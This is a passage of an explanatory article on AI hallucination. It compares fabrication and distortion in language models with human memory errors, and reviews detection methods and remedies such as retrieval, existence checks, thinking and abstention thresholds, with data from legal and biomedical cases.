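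The WikiProfile paper notes that recall failure in models has much in common with blocking in human memory, in which a person knows something but temporarily can't retrieve it. During blocking, people often keep thinking of a related but wrong word, which psychologists call an "ugly sister". Something similar happens in models through overshadowing, in which a more prominent association displaces the correct one, as when DeepSeek-V3 credited Yi Tay's paper to Kaplan.

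For someone who wants an answer, the most important difference is that a person's memory block usually ends in an abstention, while a model's recall failure can end in a false statement. A person whose memory is blocked knows that the ugly sister is wrong and says that the right name won't come. DeepSeek instead gave Kaplan's name as its answer. Models sometimes assign a high probability to such false statements.

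This difference between people and models does not always hold, however. The people in the Roediger and McDermott study who "recognised" words that had not been on the list did not know they were wrong. Healthy people often notice that they are guessing, but they do so less reliably when a false memory feels real.

### Leading questions

In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues, people watched slides of a car that stopped at a stop sign. The researchers later asked some of them what the car did after it passed the yield sign, and these people were more likely to say they had seen one. Repeated questions can even produce memories of whole events. Ira Hyman and James Billings asked 66 students about a childhood wedding at which they had supposedly spilled a punch bowl. Their parents had confirmed it never happened. Two students described some memory of it in the first interview,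 and 18 did in the second.

*Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) extends the term "suggestibility" to models. Its example is Google's Bard, which replaced an answer with a wrong one after the researchers told it why they were not convinced. Questions that assume that invented things exist, like those in PhantomBench, also work by suggestion.

But the effect on memory is different. The students came to remember something that had not happened, and they might have repeated it to someone else the following year. A false premise in a prompt does not change the model's weights, so a new conversation begins without it unless the chatbot saves material from earlier conversations. Models can also accept a false premise in their first reply, whereas nearly all the students resisted at first.

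### Confabulation and fabrication

Some patients with brain damage make false statements about their lives without intending to deceive. Clinicians call this confabulation, and it is tempting to use the same word for a chatbot's inventions. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* distinguishes provoked confabulations, which patients produce in reply to direct questions, from spontaneous ones, which need no outside prompt. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* credits these two terms to the neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman and traces a similar division back to 1901. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* notes that healthy people occasionally confabulate too.

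*Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a patient with frontal brain damage who had been married for 30 years and had four children. Asked how long he had been married, he answered "4 months". Asked how he could have four children after four months, he said they were adopted, which was untrue. His first answer misstates the length of a real marriage, so it would count as a distortion if a model produced it. His second answer, which he gave to defend the first, would count as a fabrication because the adoptions never took place.

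Many confabulations also draw on real memories, so confabulation is not the same as fabrication. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* describes patients who fill a gap with content from real memories that they have moved to the wrong time. According to what *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* calls the temporality theory, confabulations are true memories displaced in time. For example, a retired patient who insists that he is due at work might be remembering a real routine from an earlier decade. A listener who knew nothing of his career would think he had made this up, though it would be closer to a misdated fact.

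Provoked confabulation, the momentary kind that a conversation prompts, is the better comparison for a model that guesses a birthday because the question calls for one. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* reports that a wish to fill gaps in memory seems to explain some of these confabulations. But studies found no link between this wish and the severe spontaneous form, in which patients act on their false beliefs.

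Human confabulations and language models' errors also tend to differ in subject matter. *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011) describes a patient, TA, who confabulated about personal matters, including the past and plans for the future, but not about general knowledge. Language models' errors about papers, court cases and strangers' lives are errors of general knowledge. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes an exception, a woman, AB, who confabulated about both, though her doctors concluded that complications of cancer had made her confabulations worse.

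*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues that a confabulation can be true, because the term depends on how the patient arrived at the statement. On that view, a model that guessed Adam Kalai's birthday correctly would have confabulated just as much as one that guessed wrong. "Confabulation" is useful for describing the process, but it cannot replace "fabrication" and "distortion", which describe how a statement departs from the facts.

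### Predictions and labels

Two well-established findings about human memory also hold for language models. Similar memories interfere with one another, as in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with invented places, and cues help retrieval, as WikiProfile's lead-ins do. Anyone who knew the psychology could have expected both results, but they do not show that models and brains retrieve facts in the same way, because any memory that stores overlapping patterns could produce them. Cao and colleagues make a similar point about their own results.

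Language models do not share some other patterns of human memory. When people recall a list, they remember the beginning and end best, but GPT-4.1 recognised words at every position equally well. Human memories also fade with time, whereas a model's weights stay fixed between rounds of training, so its facts do not become harder to recall simply because time has passed.

The comparison is most informative where psychologists have competing theories that predict different results. One theory, ACT-R, implies that linking a name to more places should weaken the memory of each true pair. Another family of theories implies that it should make false pairs seem more familiar. Cao and colleagues' results fit the second prediction, subject to the reservation about their design. They plan to fit both kinds of model to their data, which would be a stronger test than listing resemblances.

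By contrast, calling a fabrication a confabulation predicts nothing by itself, because researchers disagree about what causes confabulation. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* lists several proposals, including amnesia combined with poor planning and control, a failure to monitor what memory produces, a disturbed sense of time, and a desire to avoid embarrassment or keep a coherent sense of self. Most of these have no clear meaning for a program that is completing a reference. The exception is failed monitoring, which resembles what happened in the Bielik models when they detected that a name was unfamiliar but generated the biography anyway.

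## Which errors are caught and which do more harm

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief they had researched with ChatGPT. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. Charlotin counts ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases in *Mata*. The invented cases were the easiest to expose because nobody could find them. To discover the misrepresentations, someone had to read real cases and compare them with what the lawyers had written.

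### Searching for a name and reading the source

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches each kind of legal mistake to the check that catches it. A free lookup tool from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, exposes invented cases by comparing citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flagging those it can't find. The tool can't detect when a real case doesn't support the lawyer's point, so someone has to read the case carefully. Only a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case, will show whether the decision has been overturned.

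The same is true outside the law. If a model says that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913, a reader who searches for the prize will find that she did win it, and will catch the error only by noticing that the year was 1911.

Some inventions also pass a lookup. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes a test set for legal fact-checkers that includes invented details about real cases, such as the trial judge's name or the length of the defendant's sentence. Each detail is consistent with the court's decision but appears nowhere in it, so someone who reads the decision has to notice that the detail is missing. A lookup therefore catches an invention only if the invented thing has a name that some index ought to contain.

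### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Both of these checks need an outside source. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a check that needs only the model. It rests on the idea that a model with no basis for an answer will give different answers when asked again. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness. The main tests used ten answers.
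2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
3. Calculate how widely the answers spread over the groups.

If P(C<sub>i</sub>) is the probability of the group of answers C<sub>i</sub>, the semantic entropy is

SE = −[P(C<sub>1</sub>) ln P(C<sub>1</sub>) + P(C<sub>2</sub>) ln P(C<sub>2</sub>) + …]

The standard version calculates each group's probability from the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in it. When those probabilities aren't available, a simpler version uses each group's share of the answers. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked for the year of Curie's chemistry prize, and the answers fall into two groups.

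| Answers of 1911 (correct) | Answers of 1913 (wrong) | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |

In the second row, for example, the calculation is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61. The top and bottom rows get the same score, although one model is always right and the other always wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six openly released models and five sets of questions. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, it ranked the wrong one as less certain 79.0% of the time on average. Ordinary entropy, which treats two wordings of one answer as different answers, did so 69.1% of the time. The method raised a false alarm when a model gave the launch date of a British television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, because it treated the two as different in meaning.

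They also adapted the method to longer texts, using GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. They split each biography into claims, turned each claim into questions and had the model answer those questions afresh. This identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

Farquhar and colleagues' method is meant to catch only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. They say it does not help with errors a model makes consistently, such as a misconception it learned from its training text.

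Semantic entropy therefore detects some inventions and some distortions, but misses others of both kinds. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai are distortions, and they would score high. Many invented references would too, since GhostCite found that they recurred less consistently than real ones. But a model would score zero if it always credited Yi Tay's paper to Kaplan, or always repeated a ghost reference from its training text. Semantic entropy would also miss most of the errors Simhi and colleagues found, which models made confidently despite having the correct knowledge.

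Newer detectors of this kind need less computation. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) proposes a score that needs one answer instead of ten. Across eight sets of questions and ten models, the score did about as well as methods that sample repeatedly. But it too relies on the probabilities the model gives to its own words, so it should still miss wrong answers that the model gives with near certainty.

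### AI checkers compared by type of error

A checker with access to a search tool doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty. The HAD detector, which was given at most a retrieved Wikipedia passage, was much better at catching inventions than garbled facts. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) made a similar comparison for legal citations, using stronger models that could search for and read court opinions.

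Researchers took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 model-written descriptions of rulings, most of them wrong. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors in the test portion with search tools and 58.2% without them.

| Type of error | Example | Share GPT-5 found with search |
|---|---|---|
| The citation leads to no case | Volume 446 of a series of law reports that does not exist | More than 80% |
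| The case name and citation belong to different cases | "Boone v. Vinson", with the citation of *Cinel v. Connick* | More than 80% |
| Altered quotation | "falls within those carve-outs" becomes "resides within those exclusions" | 95.2% |
| Misstated ruling | "These rules" becomes "any private policies" | 83.2% |
| Wrong page | 511 instead of 514 | 52.8% |

GPT-5 caught altered quotations very well, so distortion itself was not what made errors hard for it to detect. It did badly only on page numbers, largely because free databases often leave them out. About a fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Liu and colleagues conclude that misstated rulings are the hardest errors for every system to detect, but this does not match GPT-5's results. The conclusion fits weaker models better, since they found only around half of the altered quotations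 and misstated rulings, while nearly all the models found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names.

The planted inventions were probably easier to detect than those a language model produces itself. Liu and colleagues made them by citing series of law reports that do not exist, whereas ChatGPT usually cites series that do exist.

Lookups also raise false alarms. The test contained 132 genuine citations that were missing from the free database the models searched. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. About six in ten of GPT-5's flags were wrong over the whole test. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was right in 76.1% of its flags when running Opus 4.8, but it found only 62.8% of the errors. A court using GPT-5 or Claude Code would still need someone to check the flags and could not assume that unflagged citations were sound.

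### What readers notice

Most people read a chatbot's answers without using a detector. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of answers that were true, contained a minor falsehood or contained a major one. On average, people rated the true answers highest, those with minor falsehoods next and those with major falsehoods lowest. They were also most willing to like or share the true answers, and more willing to like or share answers with minor falsehoods than those with major ones.

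Some participants also saw a warning that the answers might be inaccurate. The warning helped them detect false answers without significantly lowering their trust in true ones. The warned students in Reinitz and colleagues' memory experiment, by contrast, became more reluctant to accept anything.

The experiment varied how serious a falsehood was, not whether the thing described existed. An invented middle name might count as minor, and a reversed verdict as major. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence that readers miss distortions more often than inventions. Giving a rating in an experiment also differs from deciding whether to check a claim, since a lawyer with a deadline may half suspect a citation and still file it without checking.

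Professional readers miss both kinds of error. The AI Incident Database lists a 2026 *New York Times* report about a nonfiction book on AI and truth. The book's author admitted that it contained many quotations that AI had made up or misattributed.

### Invented references in medical journals

Peer review does not reliably stop invented references. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) audited 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, and reported the results in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*. For each reference with a PubMed identifier, a number that leads to one record in a medical index, their software compared the cited title with the title in the record. If the titles differed by more than formatting, it searched four databases for the cited title. The audit counted the reference as fabricated if none of the databases contained that title,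 and otherwise as a reference error, meaning a real paper with the wrong identifier.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and found the software right 91% of the time, so a few hundred of the 4,046 may be false alarms. Topaz and colleagues did not measure how many fabricated references the software missed, but it probably missed many, because they left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, and an invented paper has no identifier of its own. The audit of 111 million references used a statistical estimate instead, and its medical total for a single month was about twice the 4,046.

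Few journals have acted on the findings, even though any reader could disprove the flagged references with a search. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remained uncorrected, which would mean that journals had corrected about 45 of the 2,810.

Zhao and colleagues found that preprint moderation and journal publication stop only a fraction of invented references. arXiv has since introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit them. Such a penalty suits invented references better than distorted ones, because an invented paper is strong evidence that the authors never opened what they cited, while a wrong year could be a typing mistake.

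### Invented cases in court filings

Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus a few in which this was only alleged. It contained 2,334 decisions in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve lawyers.

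The database's labels show which errors courts notice. Among the 50 newest entries in early May 2026, as Charlotin classified them, 40 involved invented cases, 15 involved misrepresentations of real cases and 12 involved false quotations. The numbers overlap because one filing can contain several kinds of error. Only six of the 50 involved misrepresentations or false quotations without any invented material, and two had no label. These shares are rough because the 50 entries cover only about two weeks. However, Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) also found that invented citations were the most common type in the database up to December 2025.

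The shares reflect what gets detected more than what models write. A clerk who can't find a cited case has a reason to read the others closely, and may then find that the brief misdescribes some of them. If every cited case exists, the clerk has no such reason. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out more generally that the public record contains only the instances that a court caught and reported.

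The number of decisions fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Robert reports that Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better models and tools, and that he does not consider hallucinations a major problem in the courts. Liu and colleagues, however, found that newer models do not always make fewer citation errors. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and counted citations that led to no case or to a different one. The rate fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. But that model dates from 2025, and lawyers increasingly use tools that search for real cases.

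Detected errors could also fall because errors have become harder to detect. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), a federal appeals court remarked in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law. If search tools supply real cases and the model misdescribes them, invented cases would become rarer and the database's totals would fall, even if the briefs were no more accurate. Judges may also have stopped writing about every instance. The quarterly totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

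### The argument that invention does more harm

Invented legal authorities can undo a legal decision. In April 2026 a Québec court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist. In May the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order and suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, after finding two invented and two misrepresented cases. The people who file such material also face consequences. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counts 97 fines and 59 disciplinary referrals among the 524 American instances of 2025. Outside the courts, ChatGPT falsely said that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual, had murdered his own children.

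Inventions are arguably easy to contain once somebody checks for them. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of ChatGPT's invented cases, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his opinion as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, at first included the full text of the invented case, with links to other invented cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. UNC Law Library reports that by June 2026 only one other court had cited the invented case, and it did so while disciplining a lawyer.

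That reply works for things that an index would list, but it does not help Holmen, because no register lists the crimes a person did not commit. It also does not help a doctor who reads an AI-generated transcript of a consultation. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites research in which OpenAI's transcription program Whisper added invented content to transcripts of medical conversations. Only the recording or someone who remembers the conversation could show that the content was invented.

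### The argument that distortion does more harm

Readers have less reason to suspect a distortion than an invention. LeanLaw, a legal software company, quotes researchers at Stanford as saying that citing a real case for something it does not support may be more dangerous than inventing a case, because the error is harder to spot. A lawyer who confirms that the case exists may not check what it says.

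Distortions can also spread further before anyone objects. The wrong title for the "AugMix" paper spread widely but probably did little harm, since readers could still find the paper. A wrong dose or deadline could spread the same way and do much more harm.

A distortion is milder than an invention when it affects a page number or most dates, but not when it affects a person's role. When ChatGPT reversed Brian Hood's role in the bribery scandal, the error was as damaging as an invented crime. The harm depends mainly on what is falsely claimed about someone or what someone does as a result. Whether the thing described exists matters more for how long the error lasts.

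The total harm from one kind of error is roughly

number of errors × share that nobody catches × average harm of an uncaught error

Suppose that an uncaught invention does 20 times as much harm as an uncaught distortion, and that readers catch 90% of inventions but only 20% of distortions. Each invention then does 20 × 0.1 = 2 units of harm on average, and each distortion does 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so distortions do more harm in total only if they are more than 2.5 times as common. Linardon and colleagues' test of GPT-4o found 64 distorted references and 35 invented ones, a ratio of 1.8, so on these assumptions the inventions would do more harm. If an uncaught invention did only ten times as much harm as an uncaught distortion, the threshold would fall to 1.25, and the distortions would do more.

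Of these quantities, researchers have come closest to measuring the number of invented references. The *Lancet* audit treated reference errors separately and gave no comparable count of them in its main results. It also did not check whether the real papers supported the sentences that cited them. The share of distortions that readers catch is known only from tests in which errors were planted and checkers were told to look for them. To estimate that share for court filings, researchers would have to draw briefs at random and have lawyers read every case cited in them.

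## Which remedies work for which error

A model that never learned a fact has to look it up or abstain, while a model that stores the fact only has to recall it, so a remedy for one kind of error may do little for the other. Some remedies also replace one kind of error with another, as happened in early legal research tools.

### Retrieval in legal research tools

In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds the best matches to the prompt. This should help with errors from ignorance, because the passages can contain facts missing from the model's weights. It should also expose invented names, because a search for them ought to find nothing.

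In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested three products that answer lawyers' questions this way. They assembled 202 questions, registered them in advance and marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and answers without a source as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
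|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Over 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 |

GPT-4, working without retrieval, hallucinated more often than any of the legal research tools. But much of Ask Practical Law AI's advantage came from how rarely it answered. Neither its answers nor those from Westlaw's product were significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

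Many of the remaining errors were distortions of real sources. Westlaw's product cited *Robers v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, for the opposite of what the court had decided. Some errors were still inventions, including a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

Retrieval can also turn an invented name into a distortion. A question about Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, produced a real case in which a different judge had written the opinion. The researchers suspect that the search matched stray words, since the document used "judge" nine times and the plaintiff was named William Luther. A search that ranks passages by similarity always has a best match, even when nothing in the collection is about the name.

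Better retrieval would fix only some of these errors. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's product, where 61% involved faulty reasoning about the documents. The rates are weak evidence about current products, because the tests date from spring 2024 and the researchers deliberately chose hard questions.

### Existence checks for references

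Academic search tools go further by taking the writing of references away from the model. Aaron Tay, the librarian who described how ghost references spread, explains one way to do this:

1. The program searches an index of papers and labels each result, for example R1 or R2.
2. The model drafts an answer that cites only the labels.
3. Ordinary code compares each label with the list of results and makes the model try again if one is not on it.
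4. Code fills in the references from the index.

When a tool never has its model write an author list or a DOI, the model cannot assemble a chimeric reference. In 2026 Tay ran 50 references from each of two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a verification service. None was invented. The service matched 93 of the 100, 14 of them with small errors, mostly in the year or publication name. It flagged the other seven as suspicious, but Tay checked them by hand and found that all seven were real. One of the titles was missing a word and read "Unseen" instead of "Cite Unseen".

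Finding zero invented references out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, far below the 20% that Linardon and colleagues found when GPT-4o wrote references from memory. Most of the small errors that remain come from the index, not the model.

An existence check misses a ghost reference that the index already contains. It also doesn't show whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it. Some newer programs, such as SemanticCite, compare each claim with the full text of the cited paper, though Tay doubts that any method can guarantee a faithful summary.

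### Thinking before answering

Thinking adds no outside information, so it should mainly help with facts the model already stores. Consistent with this, Calderon and colleagues found on WikiProfile that thinking recovered a far larger share of stored facts than of facts the models did not store.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps models recall facts. They used three models whose thinking can be switched on and off, so they could compare the two modes with the same weights, and sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 short factual questions. Thinking always raised the chance that at least one answer was correct, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Complex questions did not benefit more than simple ones, so the gain did not come mainly from breaking problems into steps. Experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash point to two mechanisms.

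The first is a computational buffer. Every extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers, whatever the token's content. The researchers replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. The share of correct answers rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length of the text mattered. But on SimpleQA Verified, results got worse beyond about 2,000 tokens.

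The second mechanism is factual priming, in which writing down related facts makes the answer easier to recall. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then deleted the statement that gave the answer, switched thinking off and put the rest of the list in the prompt. The model still answered correctly, but it failed when they gave it meaningless text instead. Across both sets of questions, recalled facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length.

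Ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% on single answers, which suggests that the buffer alone provides most of the benefit for someone who asks once. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gain to priming, but they mainly measure whether at least one of many answers is correct.

Priming can also mislead, because the model may recall the related facts wrongly. The researchers used web search to check every fact the model wrote while thinking. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were correct when all of these facts were true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Question difficulty explains part of that gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. Keeping only the answers that followed true facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. This is a roundabout remedy, since a system that can search the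 web could look up the answer instead. Checking facts this way may be more useful in training, as a way to reward accurate thinking. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models do not do their best thinking on recall questions by default, and that further training helps.

A model has nothing to recall about a thing that does not exist, so any specific "facts" it writes about that thing will also be inventions. This may be one reason the thinking models in PhantomBench described invented things more often than most other models, although Jung and Gonen also found that GPT-OSS invented less when it thought for longer.

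### A scoring rule for abstention

Abstention is meant to prevent errors a model makes because it doesn't know the answer. Under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, if a wrong answer loses 3 points, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 75% confident.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of answering each of the first 60 correctly and a 30% chance for each of the other 40, and it can distinguish the two groups.

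| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score without penalty | Score with 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It answers everything | 69 | 31 | 0 | 69 | −24 |
| It answers only above 75% | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

The threshold removes 28 wrong answers but also 12 correct ones. A user who can easily check an answer might prefer the first row.

Real models follow such rules only loosely. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions with stated confidence thresholds. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but when wrong answers were penalized 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. With no stated threshold, models may set a low one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B generally answered unless its confidence was below about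 39%.

### Instructions to abstain and what they cost

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of mentioning abstention. The main test used 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion weights) and 500 questions that stated a threshold of 75%. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

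At a threshold of 50%, one version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions. When Moon told it never to abstain, it answered 32% of those 483 correctly, so the threshold instruction had suppressed about 155 correct answers.

Moon also tried having a separate program apply the threshold. The program took the model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be right, corrected that estimate using questions with known answers, and withheld the answer if the corrected estimate was below the threshold. At a 50% threshold, the models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" line, they had answered only 7% and got 82% of those right. But the correction did not always transfer. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to questions about entities of varying popularity, the models scored worse at a 75% threshold than if they had always abstained.

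*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) compared an instruction with a different outside check, which blocks answers that vary between samples or overlap little with the supplied text. The instruction made GPT-4o decline one of ten answerable questions, while the check blocked none of them. But when two supplied sources contradicted each other, the check let through seven of ten unsupported answers because the model consistently followed one source. The test is tiny and the models are old, but semantic entropy also misses consistent errors.

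### Training a model to follow a threshold

Earlier attempts to train one model to follow many thresholds had failed. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to a step in the usual training method. The method samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary.

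Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. At a threshold of 50%, the rewards are 1 and −1, which the method leaves unchanged. At 90%, the rewards are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into 1 and −1 as well. This removes the larger penalty, so training does little to make the model treat the two thresholds differently.

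He and colleagues dropped the division. Because the largest penalties could then destabilise training, they also multiplied every reward by (1 − p)<sup>b</sup>, where p is the threshold, and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. If the model's chance of being right is q, the average reward for answering is

(1 − p)<sup>b−1</sup>(q − p)

This is positive only when q is greater than p, so the scaling leaves the best policy unchanged.

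The trained model with 4 billion weights abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and on 49% at a threshold of 90%, averaged over eight tests of mathematics, science and factual knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, so raising the threshold had a clear effect, but accuracy was still below 90%.

The method did much less for obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a larger model with 30 billion weights fell short of the stated accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points, compared with 37.2 after ordinary training. It abstained more often, but the answers it still gave were hardly more accurate. He and colleagues point out that errors on such tests often come from missing knowledge. Missing knowledge explains the model's wrong answers, but not why it answered instead of abstaining.

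Learned abstention can also be brittle. Moon trained OLMo 3 to abstain according to a threshold, and with the threshold at 75%, the model answered only 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered to more than 93%.

### Abstention in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business, reports wrong answers separately from abstentions. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. The results below for two of the top models are approximate and derived from the published November 2026 scores. The last column applies Kalai and colleagues' 3-point penalty.

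| Model and setting | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Net score | Score with 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers of any model, but on most of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it was not among the top three by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

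Models have improved quickly on this test. The best ones scored slightly above zero when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, and the company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested 14 models in August 2026 with thinking off. Their 3,000 questions concerned invented things, obscure true facts, events after the knowledge cutoff and details deleted from a supplied document. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged on 86% of the questions, answered 11% wrongly and answered 3% correctly. Claude 5 Sonnet abstained or hedged less often (74%) and gave more wrong answers (16%) but also more correct ones (10%). GPT-5.4-mini answered 63% wrongly. Compared with human markers, the automatic marking exaggerated the differences between models.

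Models that scored well on invented entities also tended to score well on obscure facts. But Şenol and colleagues give credit for abstaining on both, so the correlation does not show that these models can tell the two apart.

### Familiarity gates and questions about names

A familiarity gate would make a model abstain whenever its internal signal of recognising a name is weak. The steering experiments showed that this signal can control refusals, but it separates rare names from invented ones imperfectly, so the model would also decline questions about many real people. A gate would also not have stopped Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy, because the model recognised his name but attributed to him a paper he hadn't written. Familiarity gating therefore suits questions about unfamiliar names better than questions about well-known people.

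Merging people who share a name calls for a different remedy: a chatbot could ask which Dick Hanley the user means. An answer such as "the swimmer" might be enough to retrieve the right facts. Chen and Zhang's models correctly judged almost every pair of namesakes once they had a short description of each person. This result supports giving the model such details, but it does not measure how well asking users for them works or how often a model would detect that it needs to ask.

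In Ashley MacIsaac's case, the program needed to sort the pages it found by person before summarising them, much as D-FActScore sorts claims. Asking users whom they meant would not have helped, since anyone who searched for his full name had already made that clear.

### Remedies by type of error

Most tests of remedies record whether an answer was wrong, but not whether the model stored the right one, so the last two columns of this table have many gaps. A dash means none of the studies discussed gives evidence on that combination.

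| Remedy | Fabrication | Distortion | Merged namesakes | Error from ignorance | Error despite knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Reduces it, but some survives | Leaves many and can create new ones | Can cause them | – | – |
| Existence check | Catches most invented references | Misses false claims about real works | – | – | – |
| Thinking | Mixed results | Improves recall, unless the recalled facts are false | – | Small effect | Corrects about half |
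| Steering | Can cause refusals | – | – | Small effect | Corrects up to about a fifth |
| Instruction to abstain | Large reduction | Fewer wrong answers, but many correct ones lost | – | – | – |
| Training to follow a threshold | – | Weak on obscure facts | – | – | – |
| Familiarity gate | Likely to help, at a cost in rare real names | – | – | Likely to miss familiar names | – |
| Asking which person is meant | – | – | Likely to help, since descriptions do | – | – |
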